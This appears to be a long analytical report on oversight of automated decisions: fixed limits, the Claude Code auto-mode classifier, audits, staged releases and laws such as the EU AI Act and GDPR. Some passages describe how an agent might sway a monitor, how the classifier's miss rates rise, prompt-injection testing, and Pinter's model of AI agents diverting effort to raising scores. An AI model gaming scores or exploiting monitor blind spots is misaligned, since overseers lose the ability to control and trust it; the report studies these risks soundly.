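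## What can replace approval of each decision?

An employee can override a decision only after seeing it. When a lender approves 9,200 loans a month without human review, it needs other ways to prevent bad decisions, notice them or limit the harm they do. It can set fixed limits, check actions automatically, watch for changes in the data, test new versions of the system on a few cases, restore old versions and audit decisions at random. Each method has a weakness that another can partly make up for.

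### Fixed limits

The simplest method is to bar the system from making some decisions. In autumn 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from pre-approved options, using photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data. It treats only adults, offers only medicines applied to the skin, and does not cover severe acne. Even if the system learned something wrong, it could prescribe only a treatment on the list, though that treatment might be wrong for the patient.

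Such a limit works even when the system is confident and wrong, unlike escalation based on the system's confidence. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, reports that plain confidence thresholds are sufficient only under restrictive conditions.

General-purpose agents are harder to limit. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) describes how three companies use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Engineers at Nuro, the self-driving company, ban the most dangerous commands. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the agent's automatic check never to approve messages to other people. A list of banned commands lets through anything its writers did not think of, which Nolla's list of permitted actions would exclude. But nobody can list everything a coding agent might usefully do, so firms that use one have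 to rely partly on bans.

A limit also lasts only as long as the people who can change it want to keep it. On the earlier estimate, capping Zillow's home purchases at the previous quarter's pace would have reduced its loss from $304 million to about $120 million. But Zillow's managers were pushing to buy more homes, so they would probably have raised the cap.

### An automatic check on actions

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission, combines limits with judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode sorts actions. Tools that can only read or search run freely. Edits inside the project folder also run freely, because version control keeps earlier states of the files and lets a programmer review and reverse the changes. Most other actions go to the classifier, which applies more than 20 rules. These rules cover actions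 that destroy data, send it outside the user's own environment, weaken security or bypass review of shared systems. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withheld these because an agent might sway the classifier, for example by arguing that the user had implicitly agreed to a deletion. The classifier did worse on a test of unauthorised actions when Anthropic's engineers included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. A check on actions also remains useful if a model learns to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. If the actions look harmless but the reasoning reveals a bad intention, a monitor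 that reads the reasoning can catch it.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, it stopped 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged, and it reduced these false alarms to 0.4 percent. But in a test on 52 real harmful actions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true share missed with both stages could have been from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for people who read each request carefully.

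Claude Code returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and false alarms alone should rarely trigger this. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.4 percent of harmless actions, any three harmless actions in a row would have about a 1 in 16 million chance of all being blocked. Twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. A return to human approval therefore usually means that the agent keeps trying something the rules forbid, or that the rules do not suit the task. Both problems are worth a person's time, but if the agent is running in a mode that cannot ask a user, Claude Code ends the process.

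Counting blocks is a poor way to judge the check. At Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, one team found at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 actions, all harmless, would still have about a 10 percent chance of containing a block. One Gusto engineer said the blocks made sense, but the team would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out how often they do.

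### Why the production figures are not an experiment

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 percent of those in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not requested. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, the score for damage to a live system.

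Users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, and some chose according to the risk. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and verifies each action by hand, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage. Manual approval would then look worse than auto mode even if it were just as safe for any given task.

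The published percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, 126 in each contain serious harm, and the systems flag all of these. If the systems flag 2,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions contain serious harm. If they flag 5,250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents that run longer give them more to flag, the rate is 2.4 percent. The two modes would be equally safe, and the published percentages cannot rule this out.

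The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because people who approve actions by hand may be more careful in general, and people may give auto mode larger tasks. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Still, the figures make it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than ordinary manual approval, and they are consistent with the study of 1,053 testers, in which the classifier stopped far more planted commands than people did. Anthropic could have settled the question in August 2026 by making auto mode the default for a random half of accounts and comparing all the sessions in both halves.

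### Alarms

An alarm monitors the overall pattern of cases or results instead of individual actions. The stability index described earlier would alert the consumer lender to a surge of self-employed applicants, but not to a rise in rents that leaves the applications looking the same. The lender can detect that kind of change by setting an alarm on the results of random audits.

Suppose officers assess 100 of the 9,200 cleared loans each month, using everything they can find out, including local news. At the usual error rate of 0.5 percent, they should find a mistake about every two months. If the lender investigates whenever they find three or more in a month, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in six years. If rising rents push the error rate to 5 percent, there is an 88 percent chance that the audit will trigger an investigation in the first month, whereas the defaults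 could take a year to appear. The audits cost $800 a month, and the higher error rate would cost an extra $165,600 a month if it went undetected.

A more sensitive alarm would go off at two mistakes. It would have a 96 percent chance of catching the change in the first month, but would give a false alarm about once a year. The lender can probably tolerate that. A firm with 200 such alarms would get about four false ones a week, and its staff might stop investigating them.

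Audits remove most of the work of approval, but officers still need the same skill at recognising mistakes. All the figures above assume that they recognise every mistake they see. If they recognise 80 percent, the alarm set at three mistakes has a 77 percent chance of going off in the first month. If they do no better than the testers who approved Claude Code's commands, the chance is 3 percent.

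### Trying a new version on a few cases

Many bad surprises come from updates, so a firm can first use a new version on a small random share of cases. If the lender uses the new version for 5 percent of its loans and a fault makes all of that version's automatic decisions wrong for a month, the lender loses $184,000 instead of $3.68 million.

A small trial is much worse at revealing small faults than large ones. Suppose 2 percent of borrowers normally miss their first payment, or about 10 of the trial's 500 a month. If the new version doubled the rate, about 20 would miss it, and the lender would probably notice. If it raised the rate to 2.5 percent, the lender would see 12 or 13 missed payments, which often happens by chance. The lender would need about 8,000 loans from the new version, or 16 months of the trial, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5 percent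 significance level. Splitting all loans evenly between the versions would cut the wait to about three months, but would expose ten times as many borrowers a month to the new one.

Some faults appear only at full scale. Waymo's cars could ask remote assistants for confirmation at dark traffic lights without causing trouble while the fleet was small. A trial of that feature in 5 percent of the later fleet would have passed because it would not have overwhelmed the assistants.

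### Rollback

When an update causes a problem, restoring the previous version may fix it within minutes. This will not help if conditions have changed, because the previous version also learned from the old conditions. The lender whose borrowers face higher rents, for example, has no earlier version trained on data that reflects those rents.

Restoring an earlier model may also not be enough. If the faulty version's decisions stay in the training data, retraining can bring the fault back. An agent that returns to last month's model will still read the notes and use the tools it has saved since then, so the firm needs dated copies of both. The firm must also be able to identify the cases the faulty version decided, because a rollback changes only future decisions.

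Claude Code's design suggests that firms can decide in advance which actions need approval, based on how easily each can be rolled back. Its classifier doesn't check edits to project files, because programmers can reverse them, and focuses on actions that are harder to undo. A clothing retailer could similarly let a system change online prices without approval, since staff can restore them within the hour, but require approval for an order of 10,000 coats.

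### Releasing a system in stages

Utah's pilots combine several of these methods. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review in Nolla's pilot. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the system has issued them up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean 600 in all. From the second stage on, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when a physician notices the error. This risk is easier to accept because the system's fixed limits prevent it from prescribing oral medicines.

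Another Utah pilot has numerical tests for moving to the next stage. It uses an AI from a company called Legion to handle prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce lets the pilot advance only if physicians agree with more than 98 percent of the AI's first 250 decisions, which they review before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy. Physicians review the next 1,000 decisions after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and must agree with more than 99 percent before the pilot moves to monthly random samples. The system can therefore get at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If physicians would disagree with 2 percent of its decisions in the long run, it would have about a 44 percent chance of passing the first test, but only about a 1 in 200 chance of passing the second. The test on the larger sample is much more likely to stop such a system,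 but it comes after patients have started to receive prescriptions that no physician has approved.

In a third pilot, Doctronic also has an AI that renews prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10 percent of later ones go into a random sample. Counting each class separately is sensible, because 250 sound renewals of blood pressure medicine are little evidence of how the system handles diabetes medicine.

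These tests count disagreements, which are not always errors. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96 percent, they would disagree with 20 of the first 500. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's decisions to renew, and ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that agreement rose to 97 percent after a second physician's review. The second review thus removed about two thirds of the disagreements. A firm that counts errors should settle beforehand who decides what is an error, or it may be tempted to keep asking for second opinions until the system passes.

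### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a system gets a share r of its decisions wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no errors is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If physicians found no errors in Nolla's first 500 cases, the true error rate could still be above zero. A system with an error rate of 0.6 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of making 500 correct decisions in a row. The upper limit on Nolla's error rate, at 95 percent confidence, would therefore be about 0.6 percent. After the first 100 cases, the limit would be about 3 percent. A single error among the 500 would raise the limit from 0.6 to about 0.95 percent.

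The result applies only to adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne who were willing to use the app. It would not cover a new group of patients or an added medicine. An error rate of 0.6 percent could also mean 600 wrong prescriptions if 100,000 patients used the system.

By the same formula, a firm must audit roughly 3/r decisions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. The last column of the table assumes a weekly sample of 20.

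| True error rate | Audits needed | Time at 20 a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 300 | 15 weeks |
| 0.5% | about 600 | 30 weeks |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | nearly 3 years |

Nolla's pilot lasts one year. In that time, twenty audits a week would almost certainly find at least one error if the error rate were 1 percent, but at 0.1 percent they would have about a one in three chance of finding none. A fixed limit or an automatic check on every case offers more protection than a sample against rare errors with severe consequences, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

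Auditors who miss some errors need larger samples. When the error rate is 1 percent, auditors who catch 80 percent of errors need about 375 audits to have the same chance of finding one as auditors who catch every error have with 300. Auditors who catch 13.6 percent, as the Claude Code testers did, need about 2,200.

Repeated tests can make a sample look larger than it is. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. If the 720 attempts were independent, the success rate for similar attacks would probably be below 0.4 percent. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, there are effectively 72 cases, and the limit is about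 4 percent. The correct limit is probably between these two figures.

Checking a sample also does nothing for people whose cases are outside it, and usually comes too late for those inside it. A draft law that Utah's AI office published on 24 November 2026 would not count sample checks or checks after the fact as "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that definition, Nolla's patients get meaningful review only in the first stage. The distinction is fair, because audits are a way to measure a system and protect later patients, but they cannot guarantee that somebody checked any one patient's prescription.

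### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose physicians have found no errors in 500 cases, and Nolla then updates its system. The earlier evidence still holds for decisions that the update leaves unchanged. Where the update changes a decision, the physicians have confirmed only the old answer, so the new one may be wrong.

Nolla could run the new version on the 500 recorded cases before using it on patients. If it recommended a different treatment in 20 of them, a physician would have to review only those 20. Until that review, the error rate for similar cases could be as high as about 4.6 percent: 0.6 percent for errors the original audit might have missed, plus 4 percent for the changed decisions. This method works better for a system that makes one decision per case than for an agent, because once an agent's new version takes a different first step, the rest of the recorded session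 no longer shows what would have happened.

An update that clearly improves a system can still make it fail in cases it used to handle. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, in line with the 12 percent that Anthropic gives for all the attacks in the study, the new one would catch about 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 that the old one had caught. The number of missed attacks would fall to about 78, but a firm that relied on its records of the old version would wrongly consider itself safe from those 18.

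A firm could therefore require some updates to go back to an earlier stage of release. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs Nolla's pilot, requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocols in its approved proposal, and every party must sign any amendment. Regulators of medical devices and other products have their own rules for planned updates. Some systems, however, can be updated too often for any such procedure. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, which leaves no time for 500 audits of each version. Its customers would have to audit the releases together and accept that their figures are averages across versions they no longer use.

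### Checks with the same blind spots

Two checks are much better than one only if they tend to miss different things. Suppose a system gets 1 percent of its decisions wrong and an automatic check misses 10 percent of errors. If the check is equally likely to miss any kind of error, 0.1 percent of decisions will be wrong and get through. Now suppose half of the system's errors come from a mistaken assumption that is also built into the check. The check misses all of these and 10 percent of the others, so 0.55 percent of decisions are wrong and get through, more than five times as many. Adding another check with the same assumption would only reduce this to 0.505 percent.

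For the consumer lender, a second model trained on the same past loans would be a poor check on the first, because both would lack information about the rents. In the early version of auto mode that Anthropic described, the classifier that checked the work of Claude models was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps its reasoning from reaching the classifier, but doesn't remove errors that both models may have picked up from similar training. A different supplier's model might share fewer of these errors, though suppliers also train on much of the same public text.

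Simple rules and people with local knowledge differ more from the system they check than a second model would. A ban on a command works even if a model wrongly classifies the command as safe. At Gusto, separate software restricts which tools agents can use before auto mode evaluates any action. An officer auditing loans can read local news that the system may not have. To find out whether two checks share a weakness, a firm can test both on the same known errors and count how many both miss. If each misses 10 percent of 1,000 errors and the misses are unrelated, about 10 should get past both. If 60 do, the second check adds much less than its own catch rate suggests.

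### Who checks the checks?

Somebody has to choose the limits, read the alarms and decide whether a disagreement counts as an error, and that person may want the system to pass. Company physicians know the system well and may be honest, but they have an interest in the result. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is on the team of physicians overseeing the company's pilot. Nolla's agreement with Utah also provides for outside auditors, vetted by the state, to receive data with patients' identities removed. Doctronic's early results came from its own physicians' reviews, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review.

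Apollo kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not adjust the classifier to pass that part of the test. A lender could use the same safeguard by having its internal auditors keep a private set of difficult applications and run every new version of the scoring system on them. These auditors should not report to the system's managers.

Checking the auditors' work does not have to cost much, because each layer of review can cover fewer cases than the one below it. A second officer could repeat ten of the consumer lender's 100 monthly audits, without seeing the first officer's conclusions, for $80 a month. Over a year, the 120 repeated audits would show how often the two officers disagree, but not which mistakes they both miss, so the lender would still need to plant some known errors.

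Outside overseers can also disagree about whether the checks are good enough. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended that the state suspend Doctronic's pilot. The board wrote to the state's AI office, which had approved the pilot and so had to judge an objection to its own decision. The pilot was still running at the start of December.

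## What human involvement does the law require?

Utah decided how many prescriptions a physician had to see in each pilot it approved. Most firms that hand core decisions to software need no such permission and follow general rules. Some of these rules require a person to take part in a decision or to be able to intervene. Others require a result, such as adequate accuracy, or let a firm change its system freely within a range approved beforehand. Lawmakers and regulators rewrote or postponed many of these rules in 2025 and 2026. The best-known one, the human oversight requirement in the European Union's AI Act, does not apply yet.

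### A person who can intervene

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Software that sets a shop's prices, orders its stock or writes its code is generally not high-risk. The creditworthiness category covers only individuals, so a system that assesses a bakery for a loan would be high-risk if the baker trades in their own name, but probably not if the bakery is a company.

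These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

The postponement didn't change the content of the oversight requirement. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. The article doesn't require a person to approve each loan, so a lender could comply while using review by exception. It requires case-by-case approval only for remote biometric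 identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 covers most of the powers that make up control, but it doesn't mention restoring an earlier version of the system.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output automatically. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects the system design and working conditions that cause the bias, and discusses the difficulty of enforcing the duty. For example, a supplier could put a warning in the manual while a bank gives its officers a minute per file. Article 26 adds that the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and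 authority, but neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, and they could have done so even if they all knew about automation bias.

Article 15 requires a result from developers whose high-risk systems continue to learn in use. They must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. This requirement seems to apply to the lender that wrongly refused food-truck owners. Trial loans would break that loop, but having an officer sign every refusal would not. However, a lender that retrains its model once a year might argue that the system does not "continue to learn" in the Act's sense, although the loop is the same.

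A high-risk system already on the market when these rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could adopt a scoring system in November 2027 and keep using it without having to meet Article 14. The exemption depends on the design, but a learning system's decisions can change a great deal while its design stays the same.

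Firms must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This duty covers pricing tools and coding agents as well as high-risk systems. Since July 2026, the law has made clear that firms don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### When a score counts as the decision

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied to European lenders since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In November 2025 the European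 Commission proposed, in a separate bill, to clarify that a firm can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

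The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case said that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that, if only the bank's step counted as a decision, applicants would have no rights under Article 22 against the bureau, even though the bureau could explain the score and the bank could not. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked at real authority, whereas SCHUFA had relied on the bank's formal authority.

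The judgment does not specify how closely a lender must follow a score, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence. If the system is wrong 1 percent of the time, a careful officer who catches 80 percent of its errors should overrule about four recommendations in 500. Such an officer would have only about a 2 percent chance of overruling none, so 500 agreements in a row suggest that the loan officer isn't reading the files. But if the system is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, even a careful officer has about a two in three chance of agreeing 500 times in a row. A lender can therefore prove less with its override records as the system becomes more accurate. The share of deliberately planted errors that an officer catches would be much better evidence.

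### Britain's two tests

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union but has since loosened its rule on solely automated decisions. The old rule largely prohibited them, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* generally allows a lender to make such decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

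The safeguards apply to a significant decision if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a signature on an unread file should not count. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify cases that do or do not qualify, with Parliament's approval.

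The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer could have stopped a decision but never looked at it, the decision would not count as entirely automated under this test, but it would under the one for lenders.

A lender that fails the test faces limited consequences. In most cases, its decision remains lawful, but it has to offer safeguards. Lenders therefore have less reason to employ people just to sign off on decisions. A lender that openly automates decisions on ordinary loans can spend the money it saves on officers who handle complaints, although those officers will see only the applicants who complain.

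### Bank guidance without a binding rule

American bank regulators pay more attention to the model than to the person working with it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced their standard guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7.

The new guidance describes how a bank should validate a model, normally before first using it, then compare its predictions with actual outcomes and monitor it as customers and markets change. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts with enough skill to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A loan officer who signs 500 recommendations contributes nothing to effective challenge unless someone collects and studies what the officer notices. The guidance also recommends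 looking at risk across models, because several may share data or assumptions.

Banks don't have to follow these principles. The Federal Reserve says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

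It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these are new and changing quickly. A conventional scoring model is within its scope, but an agent that reads the bakery's accounts, writes to the owner and recommends a decision is not. A bank must choose suitable controls for the excluded systems itself. The exclusion avoids rules that could be out of date within months, but it leaves banks with less guidance on these systems, with which they have the least experience. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

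### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators had reason to consider learning systems early, because a manufacturer that needs new permission for every significant update may leave an inferior version in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts a "predetermined change control plan". According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

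Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-ray images. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, as long as each version finds at least 95 percent of fractures in a fixed test set. The company could immediately release any version that met this condition. If it wanted the software to detect tumours, it would have to return to the FDA.

The AI Act will treat learning in a similar way. A "substantial modification" makes a high-risk system legally new, so it needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* exempts changes that result from continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. The FDA reviews the plan for such changes to a medical device, but under the AI Act the provider of a lending or hiring system carries out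 the conformity assessment itself and so approves its own plan.

The provider therefore has a reason to define the permitted range broadly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls this a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment reduces the need for later ones. CERRE is a think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the paper's series. In the paper's example, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, changes the scoring weights, or receives an upgrade that replaces the underlying language model.

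Even a precise limit can allow too much change if it only compares each version with the one before. Suppose the consumer lender's plan lets the error rate on cleared loans rise by up to 0.1 percentage points with each monthly version. An error rate of 0.5 percent could then reach 1.7 percent after a year, or 156 wrong decisions a month instead of 46, without any update breaking the rule. The plan should also compare each version with the original.

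A limit on the average error rate can also miss harm to a small group. If self-employed people make up 5 percent of applicants and their error rate doubles from 2.4 to 4.8 percent, the overall rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.62 percent. A plan needs separate limits for the groups that matter.

No limit on a single system would solve the problem in CERRE's hospital example, which arises from how two systems work together. One system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. The maker of the first system releases a planned update that improves the ratings. Suppose the updated system classes 120 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk instead of 200. The other 80 may well be safer than their old ratings indicated, but they now get less sensitive alarms, and nobody has tested the alarm system with the new ratings. The update was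 within its approved range and the alarm system did not change, so neither system would need a new assessment, even though the combination might be more dangerous.

Agents fit this approach least well, because a general-purpose assistant usually has no approved purpose or initial assessment to compare a change with. CERRE asks who would be responsible if an agent with access to a company's systems began, on its own initiative, doing work that counts as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. The Act assigns new duties to whoever changes a system's intended purpose, but in this case no person has changed it.

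### What driverless-car companies keep private

None of these approaches works well if regulators can't find out how much people are doing. On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies that operate or develop driverless vehicles (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) about the remote staff who help their cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often these staff intervene. As the earlier estimate showed, the number of assistants Waymo has on duty doesn't tell regulators how often they intervene.

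The companies did answer other questions. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but doesn't require an American one. Information takes an average of 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an overseas assistant, compared with 150 milliseconds for an assistant in the United States. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. No federal standards governed any of this when Markey published the report on 31 March.

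All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A rule that merely required human involvement would not have prevented this error, because the assistant contributed to it.

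Markey's report treats frequent help as evidence that the cars are less autonomous than their makers claim. That may be true, but the rate of help alone could make a careless company look good, because a car that asks for confirmation at an unlit traffic light needs more help than one that drives straight through. Regulators would learn more from a count of requests by type, along with how long each car waited and what it did next.

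The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delays and reporting. The inquiry itself does not require the companies to publish their figures.

### Which approach suits a learning system?

The table shows whether a firm could satisfy each rule with a nominal reviewer, meaning someone who signs without reading.

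| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is a nominal reviewer enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | No, if the lender draws strongly on the score |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but a failure may be hard to prove |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from the same dates | No, the system itself must meet the standard |
| British rules on automated decisions | In force | No, so the firm must provide safeguards |
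| American bank guidance | Current but not binding | No, it recommends testing the model |
| FDA change plans | Available to device makers | No, each change must follow the plan |

A nominal reviewer therefore doesn't satisfy any of these rules as written. In practice, such a reviewer is most useful to a firm under the rules about people, because an outsider who sees a signature can't easily tell whether anybody read the file. Under the other rules, a signature can't replace test results.

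Approving a range of change suits a learning system best in one respect, because it doesn't assume that the system will stay as it was when somebody approved it. But it responds only to changes in the system. When rents rise and borrowers start to default, the lender's software hasn't changed, so there is no modification to assess. A rule about results applies whether the software or the world has changed. Results can arrive a year late, though, or never for refused applicants, so the lender would also need audits and some trial loans.

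Neither approach does much to help a person the system has misjudged. A creditworthy applicant who is refused a loan gains nothing from learning that the lender's error rate is within its approved range. A right to contest the decision before a competent person with the power to change it could help, without anyone having to review the thousands of decisions that nobody disputes.

The approaches also address different reasons why officers might check fewer loans. If they do so because the system has learned or its supplier has released a new version, a rule about permitted changes can require evidence that the new version is good enough. If they do so because they have come to trust the system, the software hasn't changed and its results may look fine for months. The drop in checking then breaks only a rule that requires effective human oversight, and a regulator would have to test the officers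 to detect the breach.

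## Do firms have reason to keep enough control?

Regulators will seldom test loan officers to see whether they still read the files, so whether officers keep reading them depends largely on whether the bank wants them to. A bank has good reason to catch mistakes that cost it money, but less reason to catch those that harm other people instead.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

The consumer lender loses $400 on each error and reviews a loan when the chance of error exceeds 2.5 percent. Suppose each error costs society $1,000 in total. The other $600 might fall on a borrower who should never have received the loan and on the landlord whose rent goes unpaid. Because the total loss is 2.5 times the lender's, reviews would be worthwhile for society whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 percent.

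Now suppose that 2,000 of the 9,200 loans the lender clears without review each have a 2 percent chance of error. At $8 each, reviews of these loans would cost $16,000 a month and prevent 32 of the 40 expected errors. The lender would save $12,800, so it would lose $3,200 on the reviews. The lender and everyone else together would save $32,000, which is $16,000 more than the reviews cost. Even an honest and well-run lender would skip these reviews unless something made it count the $600 of each error's cost that falls on others.

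The smaller the share of the damage a firm bears, the higher it sets its threshold for review. If the lender bore only $100 of the $1,000, it would review only when the chance of error exceeded 10 percent. It would also spend too little on keeping reviewers skilled. In the earlier example, raising the catch rate on doubtful loans from 13.6 to 80 percent was worth about $55,800 a month to the lender, but about $139,400 to everyone combined.

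Firms can also expose each other to a shared risk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and a task that only raises a score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Market prices partly limit the capacity that goes to raising scores. When agents everywhere do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes useful AI work more profitable. The agents' objective includes profit, so they then have more reason to do it.

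But as agents divert more capacity, a common loss becomes more likely, and this loss reduces profits without reducing the agents' scores. If the loss would destroy half of output and its probability rises from 2 to 20 percent, the expected share of profit that survives falls from 99 to 90 percent, which makes useful work less attractive to the agents. Each owner takes the probability of the loss as given and ignores its own contribution to it. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, but no single firm captures the whole benefit. Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible numbers to estimate the size of the problem, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. This is weak reassurance, because the models were in effect assessing systems like themselves.

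### How competition could push people out

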